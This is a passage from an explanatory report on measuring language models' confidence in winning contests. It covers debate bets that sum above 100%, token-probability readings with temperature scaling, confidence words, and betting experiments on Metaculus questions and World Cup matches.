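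Average bets shown to the opponent were within a point or so of the private ones, but it is unclear which private bets they should be compared with. The main text says the 50% chance was only implied in the public condition, because the opponent was a copy. But the public-bet prompt in the appendix includes the sentence about an exactly 50% chance. If the debaters read that sentence, they should be compared with the models that read it and bet privately. In that case, going public raised the opening average by 13.5 points, which suggests that models posture in front of an opponent. If they didn't read it, they should be compared with the ordinary copy debates. In that case, going public lowered the opening average by 0.6 points, which suggests that models don't posture.

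Prasad and Nguyen also tried asking debaters to consider how they might lose as well as how they might win. This slowed the rise in confidence but didn't bring the models down to 50%. The instruction is easy to add to any prompt that asks for odds, but it pushes estimates down, so it could lower a justified 80% from a model that really is the favorite as well as an inflated average.

### Why the check needs no verdict

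Suppose the side that supports the motion has a true chance p of winning, so its opponent's chance is 1 − p. The two sides report a and b. Their errors are a − p and b − (1 − p), and the sum of those errors is

(a − p) + (b − 1 + p) = a + b − 1.

The true chance cancels when the two sides' errors are added, so an observer can calculate the total error without knowing p or having anyone judge the debate. If one side reports 80% and the other 70%, their reports are 50 points too high in total. If the first side's true chance p is 0.8, its report is accurate and its opponent's is 50 points too high. If p is 0.5, the errors are 30 and 20 points. In the debates between different models, the closing reports added up to 166.6% on average, so the average report was 33.3 points too high.

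Over many debates, a calibrated debater's stated win probabilities average out to the share of debates it wins. The two sides' shares add up to one, so honest disagreement between them can't make their average reports add up to more than one.

The check also doesn't assume that the debaters are equally good. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) estimated each model's chance of beating each of the others from Elo ratings, which chess uses to measure players' strength from their results. OpenAI's o3 had a better than 60% chance against every other model. If o3 had claimed a 60% chance against one of them, its estimate would have been accurate or slightly low, and an accurate estimate from its opponent would have been 40% or less. The same study found that Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same rating as o3 when both argued for positions they already held, but fell well behind overall because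 it did much worse when arguing against its own view. A model's true odds can therefore depend on which side it is given.

If two different models debate and their stated win probabilities total more than 100%, at least one of them is overconfident, but the total doesn't show which. Having a model debate a copy of itself avoids this problem because both reports come from the same model. Its average over the two sides should be exactly 50%, however strong it is and however much one side of the motion is favored.

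Passing the check proves much less than failing it, because the check measures only average bias. Two debaters who claim 90% and 10% pass, even if the one that claimed 10% always wins. A model also passes if it writes 50% every time or copies 50% from its prompt. Copying may be all that happened in the opening round of the debates where the prompt told models their chance was exactly 50%. To find out whether a debater wins more often when it claims 80% than when it claims 60%, someone has to decide who won.

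### Weak judges and old models

The verdicts in this experiment are shaky. Prasad and Nguyen's jury of AI judges was unanimous in only 38.3% of the debates between different models, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of them. Perhaps the motions were easier to oppose, or perhaps the judges favored that side. AI judges can be swayed by things other than the content of the arguments, such as their order. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), one group of judges built on the open model Gemma was right 77.0% of the time before reading a debate. Their accuracy rose to 94.8% when the argument for the correct statement came first and fell to 29.3% when that argument came second.

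An unreliable judge lowers the odds that a good debater should claim. Suppose a debater is 90% sure that it argued better, and the judge picks the better side 70% of the time. Its chance of winning is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. A debater that reports 90% has confused its chance of having argued better with its chance of winning, and some of the models may have done this. This can't fully explain the total of 166.6%, though, because two debaters can't both be 90% likely to have argued better. An unreliable judge also pulls both sides' chances toward 50%, which makes that total look worse.

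The check is also valid despite the bias toward the opposition. Debaters that accounted for this bias should have claimed about a 72% chance of winning when opposing and 28% when proposing, which still averages 50%.

The age of the models is a more serious limit, because nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. The closest study is *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), in which copies of small models discussed quiz and mathematics questions. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, Ministral agents reported an average confidence of 98.1 after debating but were right 14.4% of the time. Debate also made stated confidence less informative. On hard general-knowledge questions, Qwen agents were 4.2 points more confident when right than when wrong if they had revised their answers alone, but 1.4 points more confident if they had debated each other.

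These agents were working together to find the right answer, which suggests that stated confidence can be far too high even without rivalry. *CRAwDAD* supports this, since it found that a model usually became more confident after its partner persuaded it to change its answer. The equivalent in a contest would be a debater who accepts the opponent's argument and raises its own odds. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that even without any discussion, five models mostly stated more than 90% confidence on 10,000 reasoning problems, although their accuracy differed a good deal.

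These results don't settle how a current frontier model would rate its chances in a debate. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, the most capable models stated probabilities that fit their decisions well, which is a reason to expect some improvement. But a model could still overrate itself in both its stated probabilities and its decisions. The experiment would be easy to repeat, since debates between copies of a model need no judge.

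### Bets that pay nothing

A bet measures belief only if it has a suitable payoff, as the second section showed. The debater prompts that Prasad and Nguyen printed ask for an amount between 0 and 100 but don't describe what a debater gains if it wins the bet or loses if it doesn't. Without a payoff, a debater that believes it has a 60% chance of winning has no reason to bet 60 rather than 95, so the ratings are only stated odds, even though they are called bets.

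Another prompt, written for a model that evaluated the debaters' output, does describe a payoff, in which a debater gains or loses tokens from a pot in proportion to its bet. This isn't a proper scoring rule, and a debater that cared only about its average winnings would stake everything or nothing. At least one debater seems to have reasoned this way, since it wrote in its private notes that it was betting high "to get the max dividend".

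If most of the models had reasoned like that, the high averages would come from trying to win more, not from overconfidence. The debates in which models were told their chance was exactly 50% are evidence against this, because those models opened with an average bet of 50.0. With a proportional payoff at even odds, a model with a 50% chance has the same expected winnings whatever it bets, so it would have no reason to favor 50. The models probably read the scale as a probability and wrote down the one they'd been given. The result also rules out the "completely uncertain" reading of the scale, under which a 50% chance would be a bet of 0.

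So the bets are best treated as stated odds in gambling language. That language may still have pushed the numbers up, since the word "bet" may lead a model to imitate gamblers' bravado. Rerunning the debates with a plain request for a probability would measure how much. The private notes don't fully settle what the numbers mean either, because Prasad and Nguyen found cases where the notes didn't match the rating.

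### Confidence in one's own words

A more basic source of inflation is that a model rates the same text more highly when it appears to be the model's own. Chat software labels each message as coming from the user or the assistant, and the model reads these labels. An experimenter can test this by putting the same answer under each label and asking the model how likely the answer is to be correct.

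Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, did this with six open models, a smaller and a larger version each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They asked about all four options in turn for each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so three out of every four answers were wrong. The models gave their confidence as a percentage, as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", or through the token probability of "true". On average, confidence in an answer was higher under the assistant's label than under the user's label, by 18.1 points for percentages, 26.8 points for phrases and 15.8 points for token probabilities.

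The gap varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points in the larger Llama and 35.4 points in the larger Qwen. Bigger models didn't reliably have smaller gaps, since the smaller Qwen's was 19.5 points. An 18-point gap would turn a 50% chance in the invented contest into 68%, above its 60% threshold.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues trace most of the poor calibration to the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, and a smaller part to the chat format. The larger Llama's stated percentages had an expected calibration error of 0.17 before that training and 0.41 afterward in the chat format. They propose presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, which lowered the error on stated percentages by 0.18 on average but left it high for most models.

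This bias seems likely in debates, since a debater normally sees its own speeches as its own messages and its opponent's as someone else's. It would fit the result that models claimed a 64.1% chance of winning against copies of themselves. After a debate, an experimenter could test this by giving a fresh copy of the model the transcript, presented as an exchange between two strangers, and asking for the chance that a given side won. If a 75% claim fell to about 50%, labeling the speeches as the model's own would explain most of the excess.

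Two things limit how far the result generalizes. First, the "own" answers in the experiment were planted, so the models were vouching for statements they hadn't chosen and often wouldn't have. A real debater chose its arguments, presumably because they were better than the alternatives, so part of its extra confidence could be deserved. Second, there are no speeches to relabel before a contest starts, so the remedy can't help a model that has to decide on a settlement offer then by judging its future play.

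### When the answer is a word

Models often express their odds in words, such as telling a user that a lawsuit is "likely" to succeed. Converting these words into numbers can add errors. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced their seven phrases evenly from 0 to 1, so "very high" counted as certainty and each step up added about 17 points. These coarse steps may account for part of the 26.8-point gap.

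Petridis and colleagues measured the numbers that models attach to probability words. They gave 19 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, eleven expressions from "impossible" to "certain" and asked ten times for the number each one stood for. They compared the answers with a benchmark that combines 20 studies of how people interpret such words. The models put the words in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The biggest difference was at "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. Some people take that word to mean almost no chance, and others an even chance.

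Models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people did to most of the other expressions. So when a model says victory is "unlikely", a reader will tend to imagine a lower chance than the number the model gives for that word.

This complicates the sum-to-one check for odds stated in words. When one contestant calls its victory likely and the other calls its own unlikely, they agree about who is ahead, and their numbers should add up to 100. But "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85 in the human benchmark and to about 96 for the models. Converting two models' words with the human values would therefore create a 15-point shortfall, which could hide a real excess of the same size.

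Petridis and colleagues gave each of 19 models a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average, and GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model, missed it by 26.8. Answering 50 every time would have missed by about 25, and four of the models did worse than that. A confidence word is nearly worthless as a measurement for such models, but usable for the best ones except near a threshold.

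Asking for a short explanation along with the number made the repeated answers more consistent for most words, but didn't bring them closer to the values people gave. It also introduced new mistakes, such as GPT-5.4 nano sometimes giving "impossible" a 50% or even a 90% chance. The prompt listed the number before the explanation, so these results don't show what happens when a model explains first and then gives a number.

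All of these words appeared without context. Petridis and colleagues cite Belem and colleagues, who found that models give the same expression a higher number when it accompanies a statement they believe than one they doubt, and that this effect is much larger in models than in people. A model that expects to win a contest may therefore take its opponent's "I will probably win" to mean a lower chance than the opponent intended.

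## Reading the odds from token probabilities

An observer who can see a model's token probabilities doesn't need it to write a number, which avoids any bias toward numbers such as 80 or 95. The simplest method is to ask "Will you win this contest? Answer Yes or No" and read the probability of "Yes" before the model has written anything. But this is the probability of a word, and converting it into a chance of winning takes further steps.

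### From two logits to a win probability

A model's raw score for a candidate token is its logit. The invented model from the first section gave "Yes" a probability of 0.44, which was 55% of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The observer can get the same 55% by applying softmax to the logits of those two words alone. If they are 2.0 for "Yes" and 1.8 for "No", and exp(x) stands for e to the power x, this gives

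exp(2.0) / [exp(2.0) + exp(1.8)] = 7.39 / (7.39 + 6.05) = 0.55.

Only the gap between the logits matters, since adding 10 to both would give the same answer. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 5 means over 99%.

The prompt has to make the model answer immediately. To do this, *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) ends the prompt with a fixed phrase such as "Final answer:" and uses answer labels that are each a single token. "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space before it are usually separate tokens, so the observer should add up their probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses both the raw probability of the first token (44% in the example) and its share among the valid answers (55%). The share can be misleading when the valid answers are all unlikely. If "Yes" had a probability of 0.011 and "No" had 0.009, the share for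 "Yes" would still be 55%, although the model would start its reply with something else 98% of the time.

The last step, temperature scaling, divides the gap by a number T that the observer chooses to fit past results. Suppose the model favored one answer by a gap of 2 in each of 100 past contests, which gives that answer 88%, and the favored answer was right 70 times. The best T turns the 88% into 70%, which requires 2/T = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, so T is 2.36. In a new contest, the invented model's gap of 0.2 then gives 52% instead of 55%, and a gap of 3 gives 78% instead of 95%. Real gaps vary in size, so software searches for the T with the best total score, usually the logarithmic score.

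The correction can be large. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to answer questions about causes with "yes" or "no" and to judge logical arguments "valid" or "invalid". The median probability of the answer word was above 0.995 in three of the four combinations of model and task, and 0.93 in the fourth. These two models and a third from Mistral got only 62% to 70% of their first answers right. Correcting 99.5% to 67% requires a T of about 7.5.

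### What a high probability of "Yes" can mean

A model that believes it has a 60% chance of winning has good reason to answer "Yes" every time, since "Yes" is more likely to be right than "No". It might then give "Yes" a probability of 99%, which would show only that it believes its chance is above 50%. Temperature scaling can recover the 60% only if the gap between the logits for "Yes" and "No" still grows with the model's chance of winning.

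Some models are also biased toward "Yes". In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about pictures, with letters standing for the two answers. Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, leaned strongly toward "yes" even when the letters were swapped, so the researchers analyzed only questions whose correct answer was yes. Google's Gemini Flash 3 had no comparable bias. If a model has this bias, its measured win probability will be too high when it is asked whether it will win and too low when it is asked whether it will lose.

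Temperature scaling can't correct this, because dividing a gap by a positive number never moves a reading across 50%. One remedy is Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the gap and fits that constant to past results. Another is to ask two copies of the model that are about to face each other. Suppose one copy has a gap of 1.1 in favor of "Yes" (75%) and the other has a gap of 0.3 (57%). The two percentages add up to 132%, so they can't both be right. If the habit adds the same amount to both gaps, and the copies otherwise agree about who is ahead, then half the difference between the gaps, 0.4, is the first copy's real advantage. That gives win probabilities of 60% and 40%. The subtraction also removes any overconfidence that the copies share, so it helps to estimate the true odds but can't measure overconfidence.

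### Other ways to use the probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model propose an answer, showed the answer back to it and read the probability of "True". In a contest, the proposed answer would be a statement such as "I will win". This measures the model's judgment of a given statement, which may depend on the phrasing. When Kim and Kang asked models to state their confidence in answers supplied to them, the models rated a correct answer only 5.6 points higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question. On one set of trivia questions, they rated the standard form of a correct answer 11.4 points higher than another accepted form, probably because it was closer to how they would have written it.

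An observer can also score a whole sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If "I will win" has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.36. Longer sentences get lower products, so researchers often take the geometric mean, which is 0.71 here. Both figures measure how predictable the sentence is, not whether it is true. "I expect to win" means nearly the same thing but could get a very different score.

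A third method applies when the model states its odds as a number. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies softmax to the logits of the tokens from 0 to 100 at the point where the model writes its confidence. Suppose a model gives 80 a probability of 0.5, 70 a probability of 0.3 and 50 a probability of 0.2. It would most likely write 80, but the average weighted by these probabilities is 71. Some models write numbers one digit at a time, and *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) handles this by averaging the tens digit and the units digit separately. This is approximate because the likely units digits after a 9 may differ from those after an 8, but the tens digit has the larger effect on the result.

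This average is finer-grained than the stated odds but has the same faults. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong, and averaging almost all high numbers gives another high number. The average also differs from the probability of the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only 4.9% of the variance in stated confidence.

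Finally, the observer can ask the same question many times and count how often the model says it will win. If the model answers in one word, the share of "Yes" answers is a noisy estimate of the token probability. When the true probability of "Yes" is 55%, the share in ten samples will typically be off by about 16 percentage points. Sampling is more useful when the model reasons before it answers, because each sample can then follow a different line of argument.

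### When the model reasons first

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, so the first token of the reply begins the reasoning, and its probabilities don't show how likely the model is to end with "Yes". The probabilities at the final answer's token aren't much more useful, since a model that has just written "so I should win" is almost certain to answer "Yes".

Suppose a model reasons about a contest ten times. Six times it concludes that it should win and gives "Yes" a probability of 98%, and four times it concludes that it should lose and gives "Yes" a probability of 2%. A single reading would be either 98% or 2%, but the average of all ten is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 59.6%, nearly the same as the 60% from counting the conclusions. Token probabilities therefore add little to the sampled answers for a reasoning model.

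Kumaran and colleagues found a way to get a graded reading from a single piece of reasoning. They cut off Gemini Flash 3's reasoning at 90% of its length and asked it to answer from the partial reasoning. The gap between the two answers' logits was still informative, and the model's accuracy didn't differ significantly from its accuracy after the full reasoning. The reading still depends on which line of argument the model took, so a contest with several plausible lines would need readings from several pieces of reasoning.

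### Getting access to the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can read every logit. If a company runs the model, outsiders see only what its interface returns, which may be just a few of the most likely tokens at each step. If "No" isn't among them, the observer knows only that it was less likely than the last token listed. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* points out that standard access also covers only the text the model generated, so the observer can't see what would have followed a different first digit.

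Pawitan and Holmes could get token probabilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo in 2024. Kumaran and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, got them for Gemini Flash 3 through Google's own infrastructure. Outside customers may not have the same access to today's leading models, and access can differ between two models from the same company, so an observer has to check the documentation for the exact model. If token probabilities aren't available, an observer can estimate them by sampling the model's answers repeatedly, which works with any chatbot. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) did this with ten samples.

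### Which measure best predicts a correct answer

In early comparisons, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than frequencies among sampled answers, but Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that agreement among sampled answers beat stated confidence.

Kim and Kang's experiment, described in the first section, helps explain how careful studies can reach opposite results. Across 20 combinations of five small open models and four sets of questions, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. That figure did not depend on what text they put before the answer when reading the token probability.

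| Text before the answer | Average token probability | AUROC of the token probability |
|---|---|---|
| The question, ending with "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question, with "Answer:" starting the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The prompt that produced the answer and the stated confidence | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranks the answers better than token probability in the first two rows and worse in the last two. Between the first and last rows, the better measure changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only differences clear of statistical noise. It also changed in 8 combinations when Kim and Kang judged the measures by calibration error. The main cause was the instruction to answer briefly. Without that instruction, a chat model probably tends to answer in a full sentence, so a short answer gets a low probability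 because of its form, even when the model is confident in the content.

These results can't fully explain the disagreement between Tian's and Xiong's groups, because both used sampled answers instead of token probabilities. But their prompts appear to have differed. Xiong's group asked for a confidence along with the answer, while Tian's seems to have asked only the question. Kim and Kang found the same split in their review of twelve published comparisons, some of which measured their signal under a prompt that asks for confidence and others under one that doesn't.

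Changing the prompt had a much smaller effect on multiple-choice questions, which are closer to yes-or-no questions. For four of the five models, it shifted the gap in calibration error between the two measures by at most 0.057. For the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, it shifted the gap by 0.148 on one question set and 0.343 on the other. It never changed which measure ranked answers better. Results from a question like "Will you win?" should therefore be less sensitive to the prompt than results from an open-ended one, though not necessarily for every model.

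Prompt changes also undermine temperature scaling. Token probabilities were too low on average after the bare question and too high after the prompt that had produced the answer. When Kim and Kang fitted a correction under one prompt and used it under the other, the Brier score was worse in all 20 combinations. The score was 0.17 to 0.20 when they fitted and used the correction under the same prompt, and switching prompts raised it by an average of 0.05 to 0.15, depending on the method and the direction of the switch. An observer who fits the temperature T on past contests therefore has to use the same prompt for the new one.

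The study by Ghosh and colleagues described in the first section also included a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations before the model answers. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six sets of questions, three about facts and three about mathematics, with 500 questions for each of the 30 combinations of model and question set.

To compare the measures, they split the Brier score into a calibration penalty, resolution, and the uncertainty of the questions. Resolution measures how far the success rates of high-confidence and low-confidence answers lie from the overall rate. The uncertainty is the score for always forecasting the overall success rate. The models got 28% of the compared questions right, so the uncertainty is 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.20. A measure's Brier score is roughly 0.20 plus its calibration penalty minus its resolution.

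| Measure | Calibration penalty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe of internal activations | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence but took about ten times as much computation. The extra computation matters little for one decision about a large settlement, but it adds up if the model has to estimate its odds after every move of a game.

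The result is narrow because all three measures were available for only 842 questions in 10 of the 30 cells, and every model came from one family of small models. Ghosh and colleagues also didn't test token probabilities, so sampling might not beat reading one token's probability, which takes less compute. Stated confidence may have done badly partly because of how they asked for it. They asked for a 0-to-100 number, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, and no two of these had a rank correlation above 0.25. The table uses the verbal labels.

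### Whether the logit gap measures confidence

A measure can predict correct answers without resembling a probability. A model might have larger gaps on easy questions only because they contain familiar words. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with a standard model from neuroscience, in which a decision-maker sees the evidence with some random error, chooses the side that the noisy evidence favors, and is more confident the further that evidence lies from the boundary between the two sides.

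They showed models pairs of images and asked, for instance, which patch had the higher contrast. Because they set the difference in contrast, they could produce many images of equal difficulty that differed only in irrelevant details. If the logit gap tracks the noisy evidence, a larger gap should mean a better chance of being right even among equally difficult images. As the evidence gets stronger, the gap should also grow when the model is right and shrink when it is wrong. It should shrink on wrong answers because only a large random error can overturn strong evidence, and such an error will usually push the evidence only just across the boundary between the two answers.

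Both predictions held almost everywhere in tests of four models, of which only Gemini Flash 3 used reasoning. In one task, one model's gap stayed flat on wrong answers instead of shrinking. On the contrast task, the AUROC for predicting Qwen2.5-VL's correct answers was 0.864 using image difficulty, 0.907 using the logit gap and 0.926 using both. The predictions also held when Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 compared two cities' populations, although Qwen2.5-VL was right only 61.8% of the time.

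The evidence was weaker for questions about blurred scenes, such as whether two groups of objects were equal in number. The gap still improved predictions of correct answers over using the amount of blur alone, raising the AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072, but it didn't shrink on wrong answers as the images became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues don't count this as a failure, because nobody knows how the evidence in such a scene should add up, so the theory makes no firm prediction. Contests have the same problem, because an experimenter can't set how strongly a debate position favors one side the way they can set the contrast of a patch.

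Even where every prediction held, the tests couldn't show whether the gap is a probability of being right or only rises and falls with one. An observer can therefore trust the gap more for ranking cases than for judging whether a model's odds are above 60%, because that judgment still depends on the fitted temperature.

### From answers to contests

None of these experiments asked a model for its chance of beating an opponent. The closest, *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025), used yes-or-no questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. Six small open models forecast each event before and after reading a news item, for 1,613 question-news pairs. Yuan and colleagues compared the models' stated probabilities with the average probability of the tokens in their answers, and checked whether each measure moved in the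 same direction as the forecasts of Metaculus users.

Neither measure did well. For the best model, the stated probabilities matched the direction of the human forecasts 35.3% of the time and the token probabilities 34.4%. The stated probabilities did better for all six models, but always by less than one percentage point. Both measures were also further from the human forecasts after the news than before it. However, averaging over an answer's tokens is a crude measure, because it mixes the probability of "Yes" with the predictability of everything else the model wrote. The models were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and they were forecasting events they couldn't affect.

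The missing experiment would be simple to run on open models. Two copies could debate each other, and after each speech an experimenter could ask both whether they will win and read the probability of "Yes". Like stated odds, these readings should average 50%. Asking each copy whether its opponent will win would separate overconfidence from a habit of saying "Yes", since the habit raises the probability of "Yes" for both questions, while overconfidence raises it for the first and lowers it for the second. In Prasad and Nguyen's experiment, the copies stated odds of 64%. If the corrected readings averaged close to 50% in debates with the same stated odds, the extra 14 points would come from how models put their chances into numbers.

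## Letting a model place wagers

Unlike stated odds or a token probability, a bet makes the model risk something on the outcome, even if only points. As the second section showed, the stake reveals a probability only if the payoff rule makes different stakes best for different beliefs. Most of the rules researchers have used don't do this, though the stakes can still help rank outcomes from less to more likely.

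### Fictional coins on other models' answers

Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) predict whether six other models would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. They read each question and a short description of each answering model, without its name, and after each round of 25 questions they learned which answers had been right. In the control runs they only predicted "yes" or "no". In the betting runs they started with 1,000,000 units of an invented currency, LLMCoin, and also staked between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction. They won the amount staked if the prediction was correct and lost it otherwise.

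| Stake (coins) | Number of bets | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Predictions with larger stakes were right more often, but nobody can convert these stakes into probabilities. A risk-neutral agent would want to stake the maximum on every even-odds bet, but each round had 150 predictions and its stakes couldn't add up to more than its bankroll. Its best plan in the first round was to put nearly all its money on its ten surest predictions and one coin on each of the others. A stake of about 100,000 would then mean that the prediction was among the ten surest, whether the model gave it 99% or 80%.

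Part of the pattern in the table may come from the growth of the bankrolls, which averaged 1.0 million coins at the start of the first round and 4.3 million at the start of the last, so the bettors could afford much larger bets later. Their accuracy also rose, from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the last. Even if bet size had been unrelated to confidence within a round, the large bets would have come mostly from the rounds with better predictions. That could account for much of the gap between 74% and 89%, but not for the 99% on the biggest bets.

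The stakes may also have reflected which model was answering more than how hard the question was. Four of the answering models got between 90% and 97% of the questions right, and the other two got 22% and 38%. Always predicting success for the four strong models and failure for the two weak ones would have been right 86.2% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the bettors.

Betting improved accuracy little, if at all. The betting runs were 2.4 points more accurate than the control runs, which were right 79.1% of the time, but with nine runs in each condition that difference could be chance (p = 0.089). The betting runs did improve more between the first and last rounds, by 12.0 points against 2.9, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.011). But they had started 4.1 points behind the control runs, so almost half of their extra improvement was catching up.

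Todasco registered three hypotheses in advance: that betting would raise accuracy, that it would speed up learning, and that newer models would be easier to predict. None concerned the size of the stakes. He departed from the registered plan by replacing one bettor, Kimi K2 Thinking, which repeatedly failed to finish its betting runs, and by leaving out several planned analyses. He ran everything by hand through web interfaces. Two of the three Grok betting runs had identical accuracy in all four rounds, so the nine runs provide less evidence than nine independent runs would.

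The control runs did not measure confidence, so it is unclear whether the stakes were better than stated odds would have been. The bettors were also judging other models. A model judging its own chance of winning also has to estimate its rival's ability, but these bettors had no work of their own to overrate.

### Bets against a market price

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, compared models' bets with their beliefs. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families on 366 open questions from Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. For each question, they measured the model's belief in two ways, as a stated probability and as the token probability of "T" against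 "F". Then they gave the model an imaginary $100 and the current market probability, and told it to bet so as to maximize either linear or logarithmic utility.

If the model has linear utility, its best bet is the whole $100, so the bet shows only whether its belief is above or below the price. If it has logarithmic utility, its best bet is the Kelly stake, from which its belief can be calculated. In the prompt's example, a model that puts Yes at 55.4% when the price is 45.4% has a Kelly stake of $18.30 on Yes.

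The models mostly didn't bet as their elicited beliefs implied. Under logarithmic utility, most of them were further, on average, from the best bet given their beliefs than a model that never bets. Overbetting alone could cause this, since a model that should put $18 on Yes is further from its best bet if it stakes $40 on Yes than if it stakes nothing. So Pal and colleagues also checked whether each bet was at least on the side that the model's belief favored at the market price. No model bet on that side more than 79% of the time under any combination of utility and belief measure. The GPT models bet against their elicited beliefs more than half the time, whereas random bets would do so about half the time.

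One possible explanation for these mismatches is that the models didn't know how to bet. To test this, Pal and colleagues had them bet on a fair coin when the market priced heads at 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models made exactly the right bet every time. GPT-4o mini and Mistral did so under linear utility and came fairly close under logarithmic utility. Llama chose the right side but the wrong amounts, and Gemma sometimes chose the wrong side. So the strongest models can calculate a bet from a probability they already know, and an inability to do that arithmetic can't explain GPT-4o's mismatches on Metaculus.

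A weaker model could pass the coin test without comparing the price with any belief. The right bet is heads when heads is priced at 25% and tails when heads is priced at 75%, so a model that always backed the cheaper side would choose correctly both times. The coin prompt also contains a mistake. It tells the model to bet $13.30 on No if its probability of Yes is 15% and the price is 25%, but the Kelly stake is (0.85 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 40% of the capital, or $40. The error affects only the size of the bet, and it didn't mislead the strongest models.

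The bets weren't random either, since a model's choice of side under linear utility had a correlation of about 85% to 90% with its choice under logarithmic utility. This consistency could have come from a belief that the two measures had missed or from a fixed habit, such as backing the cheaper side.

The first possibility is that the belief was measured badly. With token probabilities, for example, a model may answer "T" with a probability of 99% when it gives the event only a 60% chance. If the price is 80%, the model should bet on No, but an observer who trusted the 99% would count that as a bet against its own belief. Stated odds don't have this problem, but they vary between conversations, and when the belief is close to the price, a small change can reverse the right bet.

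The models saw the market price only when they came to bet, and they may have moved their estimates toward it. That would be sensible, since the price is a crowd's forecast, but a partial move wouldn't change which side a model should bet on. A model that starts at 70% and sees a price of 50% might revise its estimate to 55%, and it should then bet $10 on Yes instead of $40. Seeing the price could reverse a bet only if the model adopted the price completely, because it would then have no reason to prefer either side but would still have to bet. It is unclear how much reason the models had to trust the price. According to the main text, the prompt stressed that the market was fair, but the printed prompt calls the market "inefficient".

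The coin test therefore rules out poor arithmetic for the strongest models, and the agreement between the two utility settings rules out random betting. Neither result distinguishes a badly measured belief from deference or from a habit of betting on one kind of outcome. A useful further test would show the model the price, ask for its probability again, and compare the bet with the new probability.

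Pal and colleagues also report that models with better-calibrated token probabilities tended to bet further from their beliefs, with rank correlations of −0.46 under linear utility and −0.25 under logarithmic utility. With only seven models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.79 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so both could easily be due to chance. The questions were still unresolved, so the experiment couldn't show whether the beliefs or the bets were nearer the truth. The models are also old by now, and Smolin and Wilder's later tests, which included bets, found that a single probability largely accounted for the responses of the most capable models.

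### Forecasts and stakes at the World Cup

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) collected forecasts and bets from four newer models. About a day before each of the tournament's 104 matches, the models searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and chose a virtual stake of up to $100. The researchers settled the bets at real bookmakers' odds.

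| Model | Matches bet on | Total staked | Return | Correlation between stake and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $1,519 | −18.1% | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $1,471 | +8.0% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $8,660 | +3.7% | 0.54 |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | $6,305 | +10.3% | 0.85 |

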